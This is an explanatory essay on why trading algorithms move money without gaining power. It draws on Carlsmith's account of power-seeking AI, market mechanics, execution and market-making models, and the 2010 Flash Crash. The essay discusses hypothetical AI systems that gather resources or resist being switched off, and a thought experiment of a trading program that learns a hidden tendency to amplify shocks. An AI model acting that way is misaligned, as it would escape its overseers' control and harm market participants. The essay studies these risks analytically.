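# Why trading algorithms handle money without accumulating power

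## Trading programs, money and power: the question and its terms

A trading program, or trading algorithm, is software that decides on or places orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. Banks, pension funds and specialist trading firms have used them for decades to trade shares, bonds, currencies and futures, and private investors increasingly use them too. Human traders cannot compete with them at some parts of the job, such as reacting to a price change in a millionth of a second.

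Money is one of the most convertible resources. Whoever has it can hire people, rent computers, buy companies or pay for a political campaign. A common worry about advanced AI is that a capable system with the wrong objectives would gather resources like money, since they help with almost any objective. No trading program has gained power of its own, even though these programs handle money all day and are better than people at some profitable tasks.

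That record may show that software can handle enormous sums without becoming dangerous. It may also be irrelevant to AI risk, if these programs lack whatever would make a system accumulate power. To decide between these readings, we need to know why the programs stayed powerless. The question has had some practical urgency since 2026, when retail brokers began offering trading agents that run on large language models. These agents can read, write and plan as well as trade.

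### How an electronic market works

An exchange usually keeps an order book for each share or contract it lists, a running list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Traders add to the book with limit orders, which state a quantity and the worst price the trader will take. If somebody on the other side already offers a price that good, the trade happens at once. Otherwise, the order waits in the book until a match arrives or the trader cancels it. A market order states a quantity but no price, and it trades immediately against whatever orders are waiting. The exchange's computers match the best-priced orders first and, at the same price, usually the oldest first.

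Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares of a stock at $20.02, 500 at $20.03 and 1,000 at $20.05. A market order to buy 1,000 shares takes all of the first two lots and 200 shares of the third. The buyer pays an average of $20.031 a share, about a cent more than the lowest price offered before the order, and the cheapest remaining share costs $20.05. This price movement against the buyer is called market impact. If ten times as many shares had been on offer at each price, the whole order would have gone through at $20.02. Traders call such a market liquid. Liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and it can vanish in seconds because the people and programs behind the waiting orders can cancel them.

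Each new order, change or cancellation reaches the exchange as an electronic message. By late November 2026, the New York Stock Exchange had processed more than a trillion messages a day on three separate days, a rate human traders could not reach by typing, as Basar reported in *U.S. Exchanges Handle Record Volumes* (2026). Slightly more than half of American share volume in 2025 traded away from the exchanges and their order books, for instance when a dealer filled a retail customer's order directly, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026).

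Futures also trade through order books. In a futures contract, two parties agree on the price at which one will buy a set quantity of something from the other on a set later date. If the contract is for 5,000 bushels of wheat at $6 a bushel and the futures price rises by ten cents a bushel, the buyer gains $500 and the seller loses $500. Most traders never deliver or receive any wheat, because they cancel out their position with an opposite trade before the date arrives. Futures on a share index have nothing to deliver, so the two sides settle the difference in cash. In both cases, the buyer and seller each put down only a fraction of the contract's value as a deposit, so they can hold positions much larger than their deposits, and their losses grow with the size of the position.

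### Kinds of trading program

An execution algorithm carries out a purchase or sale that someone else has decided on. A pension fund that wants to buy half a million shares would push the price up sharply with a single market order, so it uses a program that splits the purchase into small orders and spreads them over hours or days. The fund's managers choose which share to trade, whether to buy or sell, and how much, while the program sets only the size and timing of each order.

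Market making, by contrast, means continuously offering both to buy and to sell, and earning the difference between the two prices. In the example above, a program that buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.02 makes two cents a share, provided the price does not move while it holds the stock. Most of the skill is in limiting losses from such moves. The program has to update its quotes before better-informed traders can take advantage of stale ones, and avoid building up shares it cannot sell.

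High-frequency trading refers to programs that act in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly, whatever their purpose. Many make markets, while others look for small price gaps between trading venues. In *Frenemies at the gates*, a speech published by the Bank of England, Jackson (2026) said that traders who once measured execution times in milliseconds now use microseconds and even nanoseconds, and that the fastest firms send orders between trading centres over chains of microwave towers, at close to the speed of light. These firms, which regulators call principal trading firms, trade with their owners' capital and have largely displaced banks as the main market makers in shares on organised venues. The biggest bring in as much trading revenue as the major global investment banks.

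The automated share of trading depends on the market and on what is counted. Australia's market regulator, ASIC (2025), estimated that algorithms account for about 85% of trading in the country's listed shares and 94% in futures on its main share index, but only 46% in futures on three-year government bonds. Global estimates are looser. In *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets*, a technical note for the International Monetary Fund, Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025) put the algorithmic share of public equity trading at 30% or more in every region they covered, with the highest share in the United States.

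Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined* gives a lower figure for the US, attributing close to 45% of share volume in 2025 to high-frequency firms and market makers that are not banks. Because the figure counts only those types of firm, it leaves out others that trade by algorithm, such as a pension fund whose broker uses an execution algorithm to buy its shares. It therefore doesn't show that people trade the other 55% by hand. Automated trading is not very new in futures. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* summarised a study by the American futures regulator of eight groups of contracts at CME, the largest exchange company. Livestock was the only group with an automated share below 70%.

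### What Carlsmith means by power

Much of the vocabulary for discussing whether software could become powerful comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money, computing power and influence over people all qualify. His central hypothesis is that sufficiently intelligent and strategic agents will by default have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their goals, whatever those goals are.

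The hypothesis does not cover software in general. Carlsmith restricts it to systems with three properties, and he is fairly careful about each.

Carlsmith defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at tasks that grant significant power when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Several smaller systems working together can count if they come close to automating the whole task. He concedes that the standard is imprecise and that the tasks that grant power change with society and technology. Trading is not among his examples, but he does not present them as a complete list.

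Agentic planning is making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The model has to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and the system has to choose actions because their predicted outcomes score well against its objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He counts a system as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal mechanism. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets this definition, but a thermostat does not. Nor does a language model that only writes a good business plan on request, since it does not choose the text to achieve an objective of its own.

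A planner has strategic awareness if its models represent, reasonably accurately, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith treats the property as a matter of degree. A later section covers whether any trading program has this property or either of the other two.

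These conditions matter because Carlsmith distinguishes systems that seek power from those that merely do harm. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, and might be more intelligent than they are. The damage from a plane crash or reactor meltdown can be terrible, but it is passive. Radioactive contamination, for example, spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. Carlsmith thinks harm from systems that do not seek power is easier to contain because they can only do as much harm as their existing power allows, and they do not resist when people move to stop them.

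The second reason is true by definition, because a system that fought to keep its power would fall into the other category. The argument is therefore reassuring about trading programs only to the extent that they really are systems without harmful aims, which we can establish only by examining them. It is also narrow, since Carlsmith asks whether people would notice and correct a problem before it threatened humanity's future. A financial loss can be ruinous without coming close to that. Jackson pointed out that a bank guaranteeing a trading firm's transactions may need minutes to get from a trade to a human response, while a faulty program can keep sending orders every few nanoseconds. So a program that does nothing to resist its kill switch, the control that halts its trading, may still do most of its damage before anyone uses the switch.

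### Moving money, causing damage, holding power

People discussing finance tend to use the word "power" to mean three different things, and confusing them makes the puzzle about trading programs look much stranger.

One sense of handling money is moving large sums. American share trading averaged $1.1 trillion a day in 2025, by Cboe's count, and programs were involved in most of it. But turnover counts the same dollars again each time they change hands. A market-making program that buys $2,000 of stock, sells it a second later and does this 5,000 times in a day has traded $20 million without ever having more than $2,000 at stake. An execution algorithm may move a billion dollars for a pension fund without any control over what the money is for. A bank's payment system also moves large sums without owning the money or deciding its purpose.

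Trading programs have also caused large damage. They were part of the crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. In 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital placed about $7 billion of mistaken orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets*. Knight reportedly lost almost $500 million. The capacity to cause such damage is worth worrying about for its own sake, but it is not a resource, because the losses gave neither Knight's staff nor its programs anything to spend.

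Carlsmith's definition picks out a third thing, holding resources that one can redirect to new ends. A useful test is who could decide tomorrow to put the money to an entirely different use. The trading industry has produced plenty of power in this full sense. The founders of a successful firm, for example, can take their profits out and put them into a laboratory, a newspaper or a senator's campaign.

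The test leaves some cases unclear. A program free to choose among a thousand shares is, in a sense, redirecting money. Because Carlsmith defines power relative to an environment, one could fairly say that the program's cash balance is power inside the market, where it helps with any objective a trader could have. But the worry about AI concerns a wider environment that includes people, computers and governments, and the cash counts as the program's power there only if the program can use it there.

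The question is why programs that move money, and sometimes cause damage, have not come to hold power in this third sense. There are five candidate explanations. A trading program may have too few actions available, since it can do little more than place, change and cancel orders. Brokers, exchanges and regulators may keep it in check because they can cap its orders and losses and can halt it. The market may limit its profits, because a strategy earns less on each extra dollar as its orders move prices and competitors discover the strategy. Any profits belong to people, who decide what to do with the money. Finally, the program may have no strategic awareness, in which case nothing in it represents money as a means to anything beyond the next trade.

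## What a trading program can observe, choose and optimize

The first possible explanation is that a trading program can take too few actions to accumulate power. A program's action space is the set of all outputs it can produce. For trading programs, much of that set is public because exchanges publish the exact messages their computers accept, so it is fairly easy to check that the action space is small. It is harder to tell whether the small action space explains why trading programs don't accumulate power, because orders move prices, and prices affect people who never trade.

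### From market data to a fill

A trading program repeats the same cycle, in some cases thousands of times a second. It reads market data, computes a forecast or a schedule, sends an order if the result calls for one, and receives a report of any trade, which traders call a fill. Suppose 300 shares are on offer at $20.02, the program forecasts a price of $20.06 a minute later, and trading costs two cents a share. The expected gain of four cents a share exceeds the trading cost, so the program sends an order for 300 shares at no more than $20.02. The exchange reports that 300 shares were bought at that price, and the program updates its record of its cash and holdings.

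A trading program can use many kinds of data. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, designed a selling program that reads the best prices, the volume waiting at several price levels, the recent flow of orders and cancellations, and the latest price change. It also tracks the time left, the shares still unsold, and each of its orders' place in the queue. Programs that forecast prices over longer periods may also use data from outside the market. The anonymous algorithmic trader in Logic's *Money Machines* (2019) mentioned satellite images of oil refineries and scores that track the mood on Twitter. The trader also said that sophisticated quantitative investors rarely intervene in a live model's decisions.

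Most firms seem to use more ordinary inputs. In *Monsters in the deep*, a speech published by the Bank of England, Hall (2024) cited a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money. The firms used machine learning widely, but mostly as simple regressions on the state of the order book, recent trends and volatility.

### The order message

Nasdaq's *OUCH 5.0 Order Entry Specification* (2023) describes the exchange's fastest connection for sending orders. These are the main fields of a new order:

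| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Instrument | A stock symbol of up to eight characters |
| Side | Buy, sell, or one of two kinds of short sale (a sale of borrowed shares) |
| Quantity | 1 to 999,999 shares |
| Price | Up to $199,999.99 a share |
| Time in force | How long the order stands, for example until the close or only for an immediate trade |

A few other fields cover details such as whether other traders can see the order and whether the firm is trading for itself or for a customer. The compulsory part of the message is 47 bytes long. Nasdaq has no separate field for the order type. Every order has a price limit unless the sender enters a price of $200,000, which marks it as a market order. Cboe's *New Order Single* message for futures has a type field, which can be set to market, limit or stop limit. A stop limit order is a limit order that becomes active at a trigger price.

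Once an order is in the book, the program can replace it with a new one, cancel it, or reduce it without losing its place in the queue. It can also cancel many orders at once. Nasdaq accepts eight types of incoming message in all. Of the remaining three, an "account query" returns only the next free order number, and the other two block new orders from a firm on a given account and lift that block. Lifting a block comes closest to gaining a permission, but it only restores access the firm already had. No message opens an account, transfers cash or rents a computer.

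The industry's common messaging standard, FIX Protocol Limited's *FIX Application Layer* (2019), also supports baskets of orders, trades with several parts and requests for an order's status. These are still ways to place orders, change them and learn what happened to them.

A trading program can take an enormous number of actions, but only a few kinds. Counting only whole-cent prices and plain buying and selling, it could send about 40 trillion different orders for a single stock. A good program makes money by choosing well among them. All of them are offers to exchange shares for money, and the reply to a successful one contains little more than the order number, the quantity and the price.

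### Selling a block of shares

Suppose a fund uses a trading program to sell a million shares within five days. If the program sells quickly, its own orders push the price down, but if it sells slowly, the price may fall for unrelated reasons while it still holds most of the shares. In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, Almgren and Chriss (1999) formulated this tradeoff as an optimization problem with an exact solution.

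They define the cost of a sale as the value of the block at the starting price minus the cash that the sale brings in. Nobody knows this cost in advance, so it has an expected value E and a variance V. The best schedule is the one that minimizes

E + λV

where λ is the seller's aversion to risk. At λ = 0, only the average cost matters. A higher λ means that the seller will pay more on average for a more certain result.

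Let nₖ be the number of shares sold on day k, and xₖ the number left afterwards. If the price impact is proportional to the speed of selling, and the price otherwise follows a random walk, then

E = F + a(n₁² + n₂² + … + n₅²)

V = σ²(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₅²)

F is a cost that every schedule incurs, a measures the impact of selling faster, and σ is the typical daily price move in dollars. Because each day's sales are squared, selling twice as much in a day adds four times as much to E, so E is lowest when the program sells equal amounts each day. V is lowest when the program sells early and has little left exposed to price changes.

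For a starting block of X shares, the schedule that balances the two is

xⱼ = X · sinh(κ(5 − j)) / sinh(5κ), where cosh κ = 1 + λσ²/(2a)

Sinh and cosh are combinations of exponentials, so the holdings shrink roughly exponentially, at a rate κ that rises with risk aversion. Almgren and Chriss illustrate the model with a $50 stock that typically moves 95 cents a day and trades five million shares a day. Under their assumptions, F = $187,500 and a = 0.000002375. When λ is one millionth per dollar, κ is about 0.61, and the formulas give the values in the middle column below.

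| | Equal sales (λ = 0) | Cautious seller (λ = 0.000001) | Everything on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 200,000 | 458,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Day 2 | 200,000 | 252,000 | 0 |
| Day 3 | 200,000 | 142,000 | 0 |
| Day 4 | 200,000 | 86,000 | 0 |
| Day 5 | 200,000 | 62,000 | 0 |
| Expected cost | $662,500 | $911,000 | $2,562,500 |
| Standard deviation of cost | $1,041,000 | $603,000 | $0 |

The cautious seller pays about $249,000 more on average than one who sells equal amounts, and in return the uncertainty falls by about 42%.

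In this model, the program doesn't need to observe anything after it starts. Almgren and Chriss prove that recalculating halfway through leaves the rest of the schedule unchanged, because past moves in a random walk don't help predict later ones. Real prices are somewhat predictable over short periods, so a program can gain by reacting to them, but Almgren and Chriss estimate that this gain is usually small compared with the cost of selling a large block.

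### Quoting prices on both sides

A market maker has no block to get rid of. The main danger for its program is accumulating stock just before the price falls. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, give it the objective of maximizing the expected value of

−exp(−γ × (cash + value of stock at closing time T))

Under this formula, a loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it, and γ determines how much more. For a program that simply holds q shares from time t until the close, it amounts to maximizing

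cash + qs − ½γσ²(T − t)q²

Here s is the current mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer, and σ again measures how much the price moves. The last term penalizes inventory. It grows with the square of the holding, so it is the same for shares owned and shares owed, and it shrinks to zero as the close approaches.

The penalty makes each extra share worth less to the program than its market price. Avellaneda and Stoikov therefore have it centre its quotes on an adjusted price,

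r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

and set the gap between the quotes at

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

where k describes how quickly the chance of a trade falls as a quote moves away from the mid-price. Their simulation uses s = 100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and a trading period of length 1. With no stock at the start, the program offers to buy at $99.15 and to sell at $100.85. If it held two shares instead, r would be $99.20 and the quotes would drop to $98.35 and $100.05. The next trade would then more likely be a sale, which brings the inventory back towards zero.

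Avellaneda and Stoikov ran this strategy 1,000 times against one that had the same average gap but always centred its quotes on the mid-price. Their strategy earned an average of $65.00, about 5% less than the simpler strategy's $68.40, because it avoided accumulating inventory. Its final inventory varied only about a third as much, and the standard deviation of its profit was $6.60 rather than $12.70.

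### What the objectives leave out

Neither objective has a term for gaining accounts, computing power or permissions. This alone proves little because, if Carlsmith is right, an objective can give a planner a reason to seek power without mentioning it. It also matters whether extra resources would improve the program's score and whether any of its actions would obtain them.

More cash improves the market maker's score, but with this objective the best quotes do not depend on wealth. A program with a thousand dollars would quote the same prices as one with a billion. More computing power would not help either program, since a cheap computer can evaluate both formulas almost instantly.

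With ten days instead of five, the seller could spread out its sales and lower its combined penalty for cost and risk. A human trader in the same position might well ask the client for an extension, which is a modest permission. In the formula, the deadline is a fixed number supplied by the client. The program can vary only the daily sales, and its order messages don't reach the client.

Real programs are more complicated than these two. A program that forecasts prices from satellite images would do better with more images and more computers. Its engineers may buy them, but the program has no output that would place an order with a supplier. Its small action space is therefore a good explanation of why it doesn't acquire resources directly, and that explanation would hold even if its objective were badly chosen.

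### Programs that learn to trade

People derived the formulas above, but in reinforcement learning a program learns its own rule, called a policy, for choosing an action in each situation. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Because nobody writes the policy by hand, the program might find ways of making money that its designers had not allowed for.

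A trading program can act only through its outputs. In the high-frequency applications covered by *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025), a review of the field, the actions are to place, modify or cancel orders.

Cheridito and Weiss's program shows the restriction most clearly. At each step, it outputs a list of fractions that add up to one. In order, they set how much of the remaining stock to sell immediately with a market order, how much to offer at each of several successively higher prices, and how much to hold back. With five lots left, the list (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0) would sell two lots immediately and offer one at each of three prices. The last step of the calculation converts the neural network's numbers into these fractions. Training can change every fraction but cannot add an entry to the list. Within that restriction, the program learned to beat standard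 execution strategies in simulated markets.

De Witt and Pakkanen (2026), in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation*, gave their program even less to decide. A portfolio manager picks the stock, the size of the order and the deadline, and the program chooses only how much to trade in the next minute. They trained it in a simulator built from a year of minute-by-minute data on about 400 American stocks, then tested it on 4,900 new orders worth $21 billion. Measured against the price at the start of each order, it lost an average of $213 per million dollars traded, compared with $523 for a standard strategy that follows the market's trading volume.

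These savings would matter a lot to a pension fund, but they come from a simulator. Its impact formula explained little more than 2% of the variation in prices outside the data used to fit it. Such a low figure doesn't invalidate the result, since most price moves within a minute have other causes, but the savings could shrink in live trading.

Banks also use such programs with real clients. RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of Royal Bank of Canada, helped build one called Aiden, which launched in 2020, according to Verdict. Aiden reads several hundred features of the market and of its own recent behaviour. Its reward depends on how its prices compare with the market's volume-weighted average price over the period. It chooses how aggressively to trade, from trading immediately to doing nothing or withdrawing existing orders, and a separate system turns that choice into limit orders. RBC Borealis's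 account of the design gives no performance figures, so Aiden is better evidence of how a bank restricts a learning program than of how well such a program trades.

Limiting a program's action space may make it trade less effectively. In *Benchmarking deep reinforcement learning approaches to trade execution* (2025), the most effective learning program had the most freedom in its action space. All of that freedom concerned how to trade, so the finding is not evidence about programs with access to email or a bank account. But it does suggest that firms have a commercial reason to loosen the limits on their programs, so action spaces may not stay as small as Aiden's.

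### Influencing the world through prices

A program with a small action space can still have large effects. One program that only sold futures contributed to the crash of May 2010. Share prices also matter outside the market. A company whose shares collapse may have trouble raising money, receive a takeover bid or replace its chief executive. A program that could push prices in any direction would have some influence over these outcomes while sending the same 47-byte messages.

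A trading program can have such an effect by accident without understanding anything, but doing it on purpose requires a good deal of understanding. To get a chief executive dismissed by selling the company's shares, for example, a program would have to predict how far its sales would push the price down, and how many other traders would buy at the lower price and push it back up. It would also need to know how long the price must stay low before the board acts, and whether the board would blame the chief executive or the economy. Finally, the dismissal would have to improve the program's score.

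Almgren and Chriss's model covers only the first of these steps and treats the fall in price as a cost to keep down. Avellaneda and Stoikov's program influences other people slightly, because its quotes affect how many orders it receives, but it represents them as the rate at which orders arrive. Neither model includes companies or boards.

A learning program might learn to exploit other people's reactions without explicitly modeling them, but this depends partly on the data or simulator it trains on. As Cheridito and Weiss point out, traders in recorded data cannot react to simulated orders. De Witt and Pakkanen's simulator adds a formula for price impact, but the recorded traders still act as they did on the day. A program trained in it can learn that selling lowers the price, but not that a certain pattern of orders makes others panic. Cheridito and Weiss's own simulations include traders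 who respond to the state of the order book, so a program could in principle learn to provoke them.

The length of the task also matters. De Witt and Pakkanen's program receives rewards only during the life of a single order. A boardroom decision made months later cannot change those rewards, so training would not reinforce orders for leading to that decision.

Hall imagined a future program, nicknamed "Flo", that learns to profit by predicting what other traders will do. High-frequency programs already attempt this over short periods, sometimes by sending small orders and watching the response. Hall argued that if Flo made its largest profits in unstable markets, it might learn to amplify shocks, and that this tendency could stay hidden until a shock arrived. He presented this as a thought experiment and said he was not seeing it in markets at the time.

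The scenario is plausible because Flo could profit quickly, from within the market, using only ordinary orders. Human traders have the same incentive, which is one reason for laws against market manipulation. Limiting a program to a few kinds of action therefore offers little protection against its learning to destabilize a market. Flo would only have to predict other traders to do that. To influence companies or governments through its effect on prices, it would also have to predict how people outside the market respond when prices move, and have an objective that their decisions could advance.

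## The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, CNNMoney reported. Trading programs did much of the buying and selling, so the episode gives some idea of the damage that programs with a small action space can do when they react to one another.

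Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, published a joint report on their investigation at the end of September 2010. It drew partly on early results from *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), a study of trades in the futures contract where the fall began. The report is still the usual starting point, although critics dispute how much of the blame it puts on a single seller.

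### The fall in the futures market

The contract was the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day, and traded only on CME's electronic platform. Traders had been nervous since the morning because of bad news about European government debt. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser, said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the market had been running short of buyers. Buy orders in the book fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. The decline was hard to notice because the book stayed about as full as usual near the current price, and traders could see only ten price levels in each direction.

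At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the value of shares it owned. The joint report did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. Its execution algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Unlike the selling program in Almgren and Chriss's model, it did not balance price impact against the risk of waiting. The trade journalist Rob Daly called it a "fire-and-forget algorithm" in *The Telltale Trade*.

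High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the first contracts, as did investors who wanted to keep them. By 2:40, buy orders for only about 15,000 contracts remained. At 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the morning's level. The E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, most of it after 2:40.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain how it works in the 2017 version of their study. A falling price can trigger stop orders to sell, which push the price down further and trigger more. When such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent, CME's computers suspend trading. Traders can still send, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange does not match them. It then restarts trading with the same kind of auction that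 opens each day.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes, although the sell program was still running. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, at about 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, at about 7,000 a minute.

### How selling can speed up selling

An instruction to sell 9% of recent volume keeps the program to a small share of the market and slows it down when other people trade less. Its weakness is that volume doesn't measure how many contracts people are willing to keep. If one high-frequency trader buys a contract and sells it to another a second later, who sells it to a third, volume rises with each trade, even though nobody has yet bought the contract to keep.

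Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, whatever the program does. Suppose also that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale, before it reaches someone who will hold it. If Vₜ is the total volume in minute t, the program sells 0.09Vₜ₋₁ contracts in that minute, and

Vₜ = 10,000 + 0.09m × Vₜ₋₁

In the first minute, the program sells 9% of 10,000, or 900 contracts. If each changes hands 12 times, the volume rises by 10,800 to 20,800. The program therefore sells 1,872 contracts in the second minute, more than twice as many. The table compares this case with one in which each contract changes hands five times.

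| Minute | Program's sales (m = 5) | Total volume (m = 5) | Program's sales (m = 12) | Total volume (m = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 14,500 | 900 | 20,800 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 16,525 | 1,872 | 32,464 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 17,436 | 2,922 | 45,061 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 17,846 | 4,056 | 58,666 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 18,031 | 5,280 | 73,359 |

When m is 5, the program's sales level off at about 1,640 contracts a minute. When m is 12, they keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell or something interrupts it. Sales level off only if m is below 1/0.09, or about 11 trades per contract. The program follows the same rule in both cases. Its designer could not tell from the rule alone whether it would be safe, because that depends on what other traders do with the contracts they buy.

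In the real market, m would change from minute to minute, and traders become more eager to pass contracts on when prices are falling. The best evidence that they did so comes from the last seconds before the pause. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined position changed by only about 200 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. A program that sells 9% of volume would respond to those 27,000 contracts by selling about 2,400 more.

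### The spread to individual shares

The fall reached the stock market partly through arbitrage, or profiting from a price difference between two markets. When the E-mini became cheap compared with the shares in the index, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold the shares or SPY, a fund that holds them. These trades supported the futures price and pushed share prices down.

Many firms that normally made markets in individual shares then withdrew. SEC staff interviewed them over the summer, and Berman summarised their reasons. Prices were moving too fast, and the firms were reaching their own limits on positions, risk and losses. They also couldn't tell whether the prices their systems showed were real. They could not go on trading with faulty data, and many did not want to trade even if the data was correct.

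Each firm had good reasons to stop trading, but each one that stopped left fewer buyers for everyone else. The firms' safeguards paused trading at different times and in different ways. Berman compared the firms to spectators in a stadium, who can all see the field if everybody stands or everybody sits, but not if half stand and half sit.

Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, is an example of how few buyers remained. Its shares were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, when almost 500,000 shares traded. Berman found it remarkable that there was not $25 million in the whole market to buy the stock at a 23% discount. The stock rose more than 25% in the following five minutes.

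Some shares did much worse. Individual investors had left stop orders to protect themselves from losses, and these became orders to sell when almost nobody was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Some securities sold for a penny or less. These prices were possible because market makers required to keep quoting could post stub quotes, which are offers so far from the market price that nobody expects to trade at them.

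Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Investors who had sold at moderately bad prices that didn't meet the exchanges' threshold for cancellation still lost money.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data. CME's records gave the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second and the side that started the trade for each E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. On May 6 alone, 15,422 accounts made more than a million trades. The researchers sorted these accounts by behaviour.

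| Class | Accounts on May 6 | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | 16 | The most active of the accounts that buy and sell all day but hold little |
| Market makers | 179 | The other accounts of this kind |
| Fundamental buyers | 1,263 | Net purchases of at least 15% of the account's own volume by the end of the day |
| Fundamental sellers | 1,276 | Net sales of at least 15% of the account's own volume by the end of the day |
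| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | All other accounts, including many arbitrageurs |
| Small traders | 6,880 | Fewer than 10 contracts traded that day |

The researchers assigned accounts to the first two classes using only data from the three days before the crash. An account therefore stayed in its class even if it behaved differently on May 6, which let the researchers test whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour when prices fell.

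The 16 high-frequency trading accounts behaved on May 6 mostly as they had on the earlier days. They made up about 29% of trading volume, compared with about 34% before. Their combined position never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000, so they were unlikely to absorb a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues also measured how the high-frequency traders' positions changed from second to second as prices moved. They found no significant overall change in this relationship during the fall, but it did change for market makers.

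The high-frequency traders' usual behaviour could still do harm in a market with so few buyers. They bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 aggressively, accepting the prices on offer instead of waiting for a buyer, and the price dropped sharply as they did so. They normally got rid of inventory within minutes, and on an ordinary day a sale of that size would hardly have affected the market.

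High-frequency traders may also have made falls steeper by selling to the last buyers at one price and then offering to buy at the next price down. Suppose buy orders for only 100 contracts remain at an index price of 1,000.00, and more selling is coming. A fast program can sell to all of these buyers and immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the selling continues and the program buys back its 100 contracts there, it makes 100 × 0.25 × $50, or $1,250. Slower market makers are left with contracts that have just lost value, so they have a reason to quote less. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 55% of the aggressive sales just before the price moved down, compared with 34% of aggressive sales overall. On May 6, their share of the sales just before a price drop fell to 39% as opportunistic traders made more of them.

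The 2014 draft of the study concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version makes the narrower claim that their trading pattern did not change. It also warns that comparing positions and prices cannot establish causation, because each affects the other. Outside researchers cannot easily settle the matter, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the first results appeared.

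Berman reported a similar pattern in the stock market, where 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume. About half of their trades that day were aggressive, so they took roughly as much liquidity as they supplied. They became net sellers along with the rest of the market in the 15 minutes before 2:45 and traded much less afterwards. He rejected both the view that these firms directly caused the crash and the view that they stabilise prices.

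### How much blame the sell program deserves

CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on one order. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. CME also described the sale as a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio. Waddell & Reed said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the E-mini at the time. Both companies had an interest in playing down the order, but given their figures, it is fair to ask how such a small share of trading could bring down the market.

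Part of the answer is that total volume is the wrong comparison, because much of it consisted of intermediaries passing contracts to one another, and it rose as the market got worse. The 35,000 contracts sold before the pause were almost six times what high-frequency traders and market makers together were prepared to hold. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, a study of several historical crashes, concludes that large sales can move prices a long way even in very liquid markets, and that selling quickly probably makes the temporary part of the fall worse.

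The program accounted for a little over a third of the roughly 94,000 contracts that fundamental sellers sold during the fall. Fundamental buyers also bought heavily, but the two groups' net trades left about 34,000 contracts for others to absorb, close to the amount the program sold. Without the program, buying and selling by investors might have been roughly in balance, assuming nobody else behaved differently.

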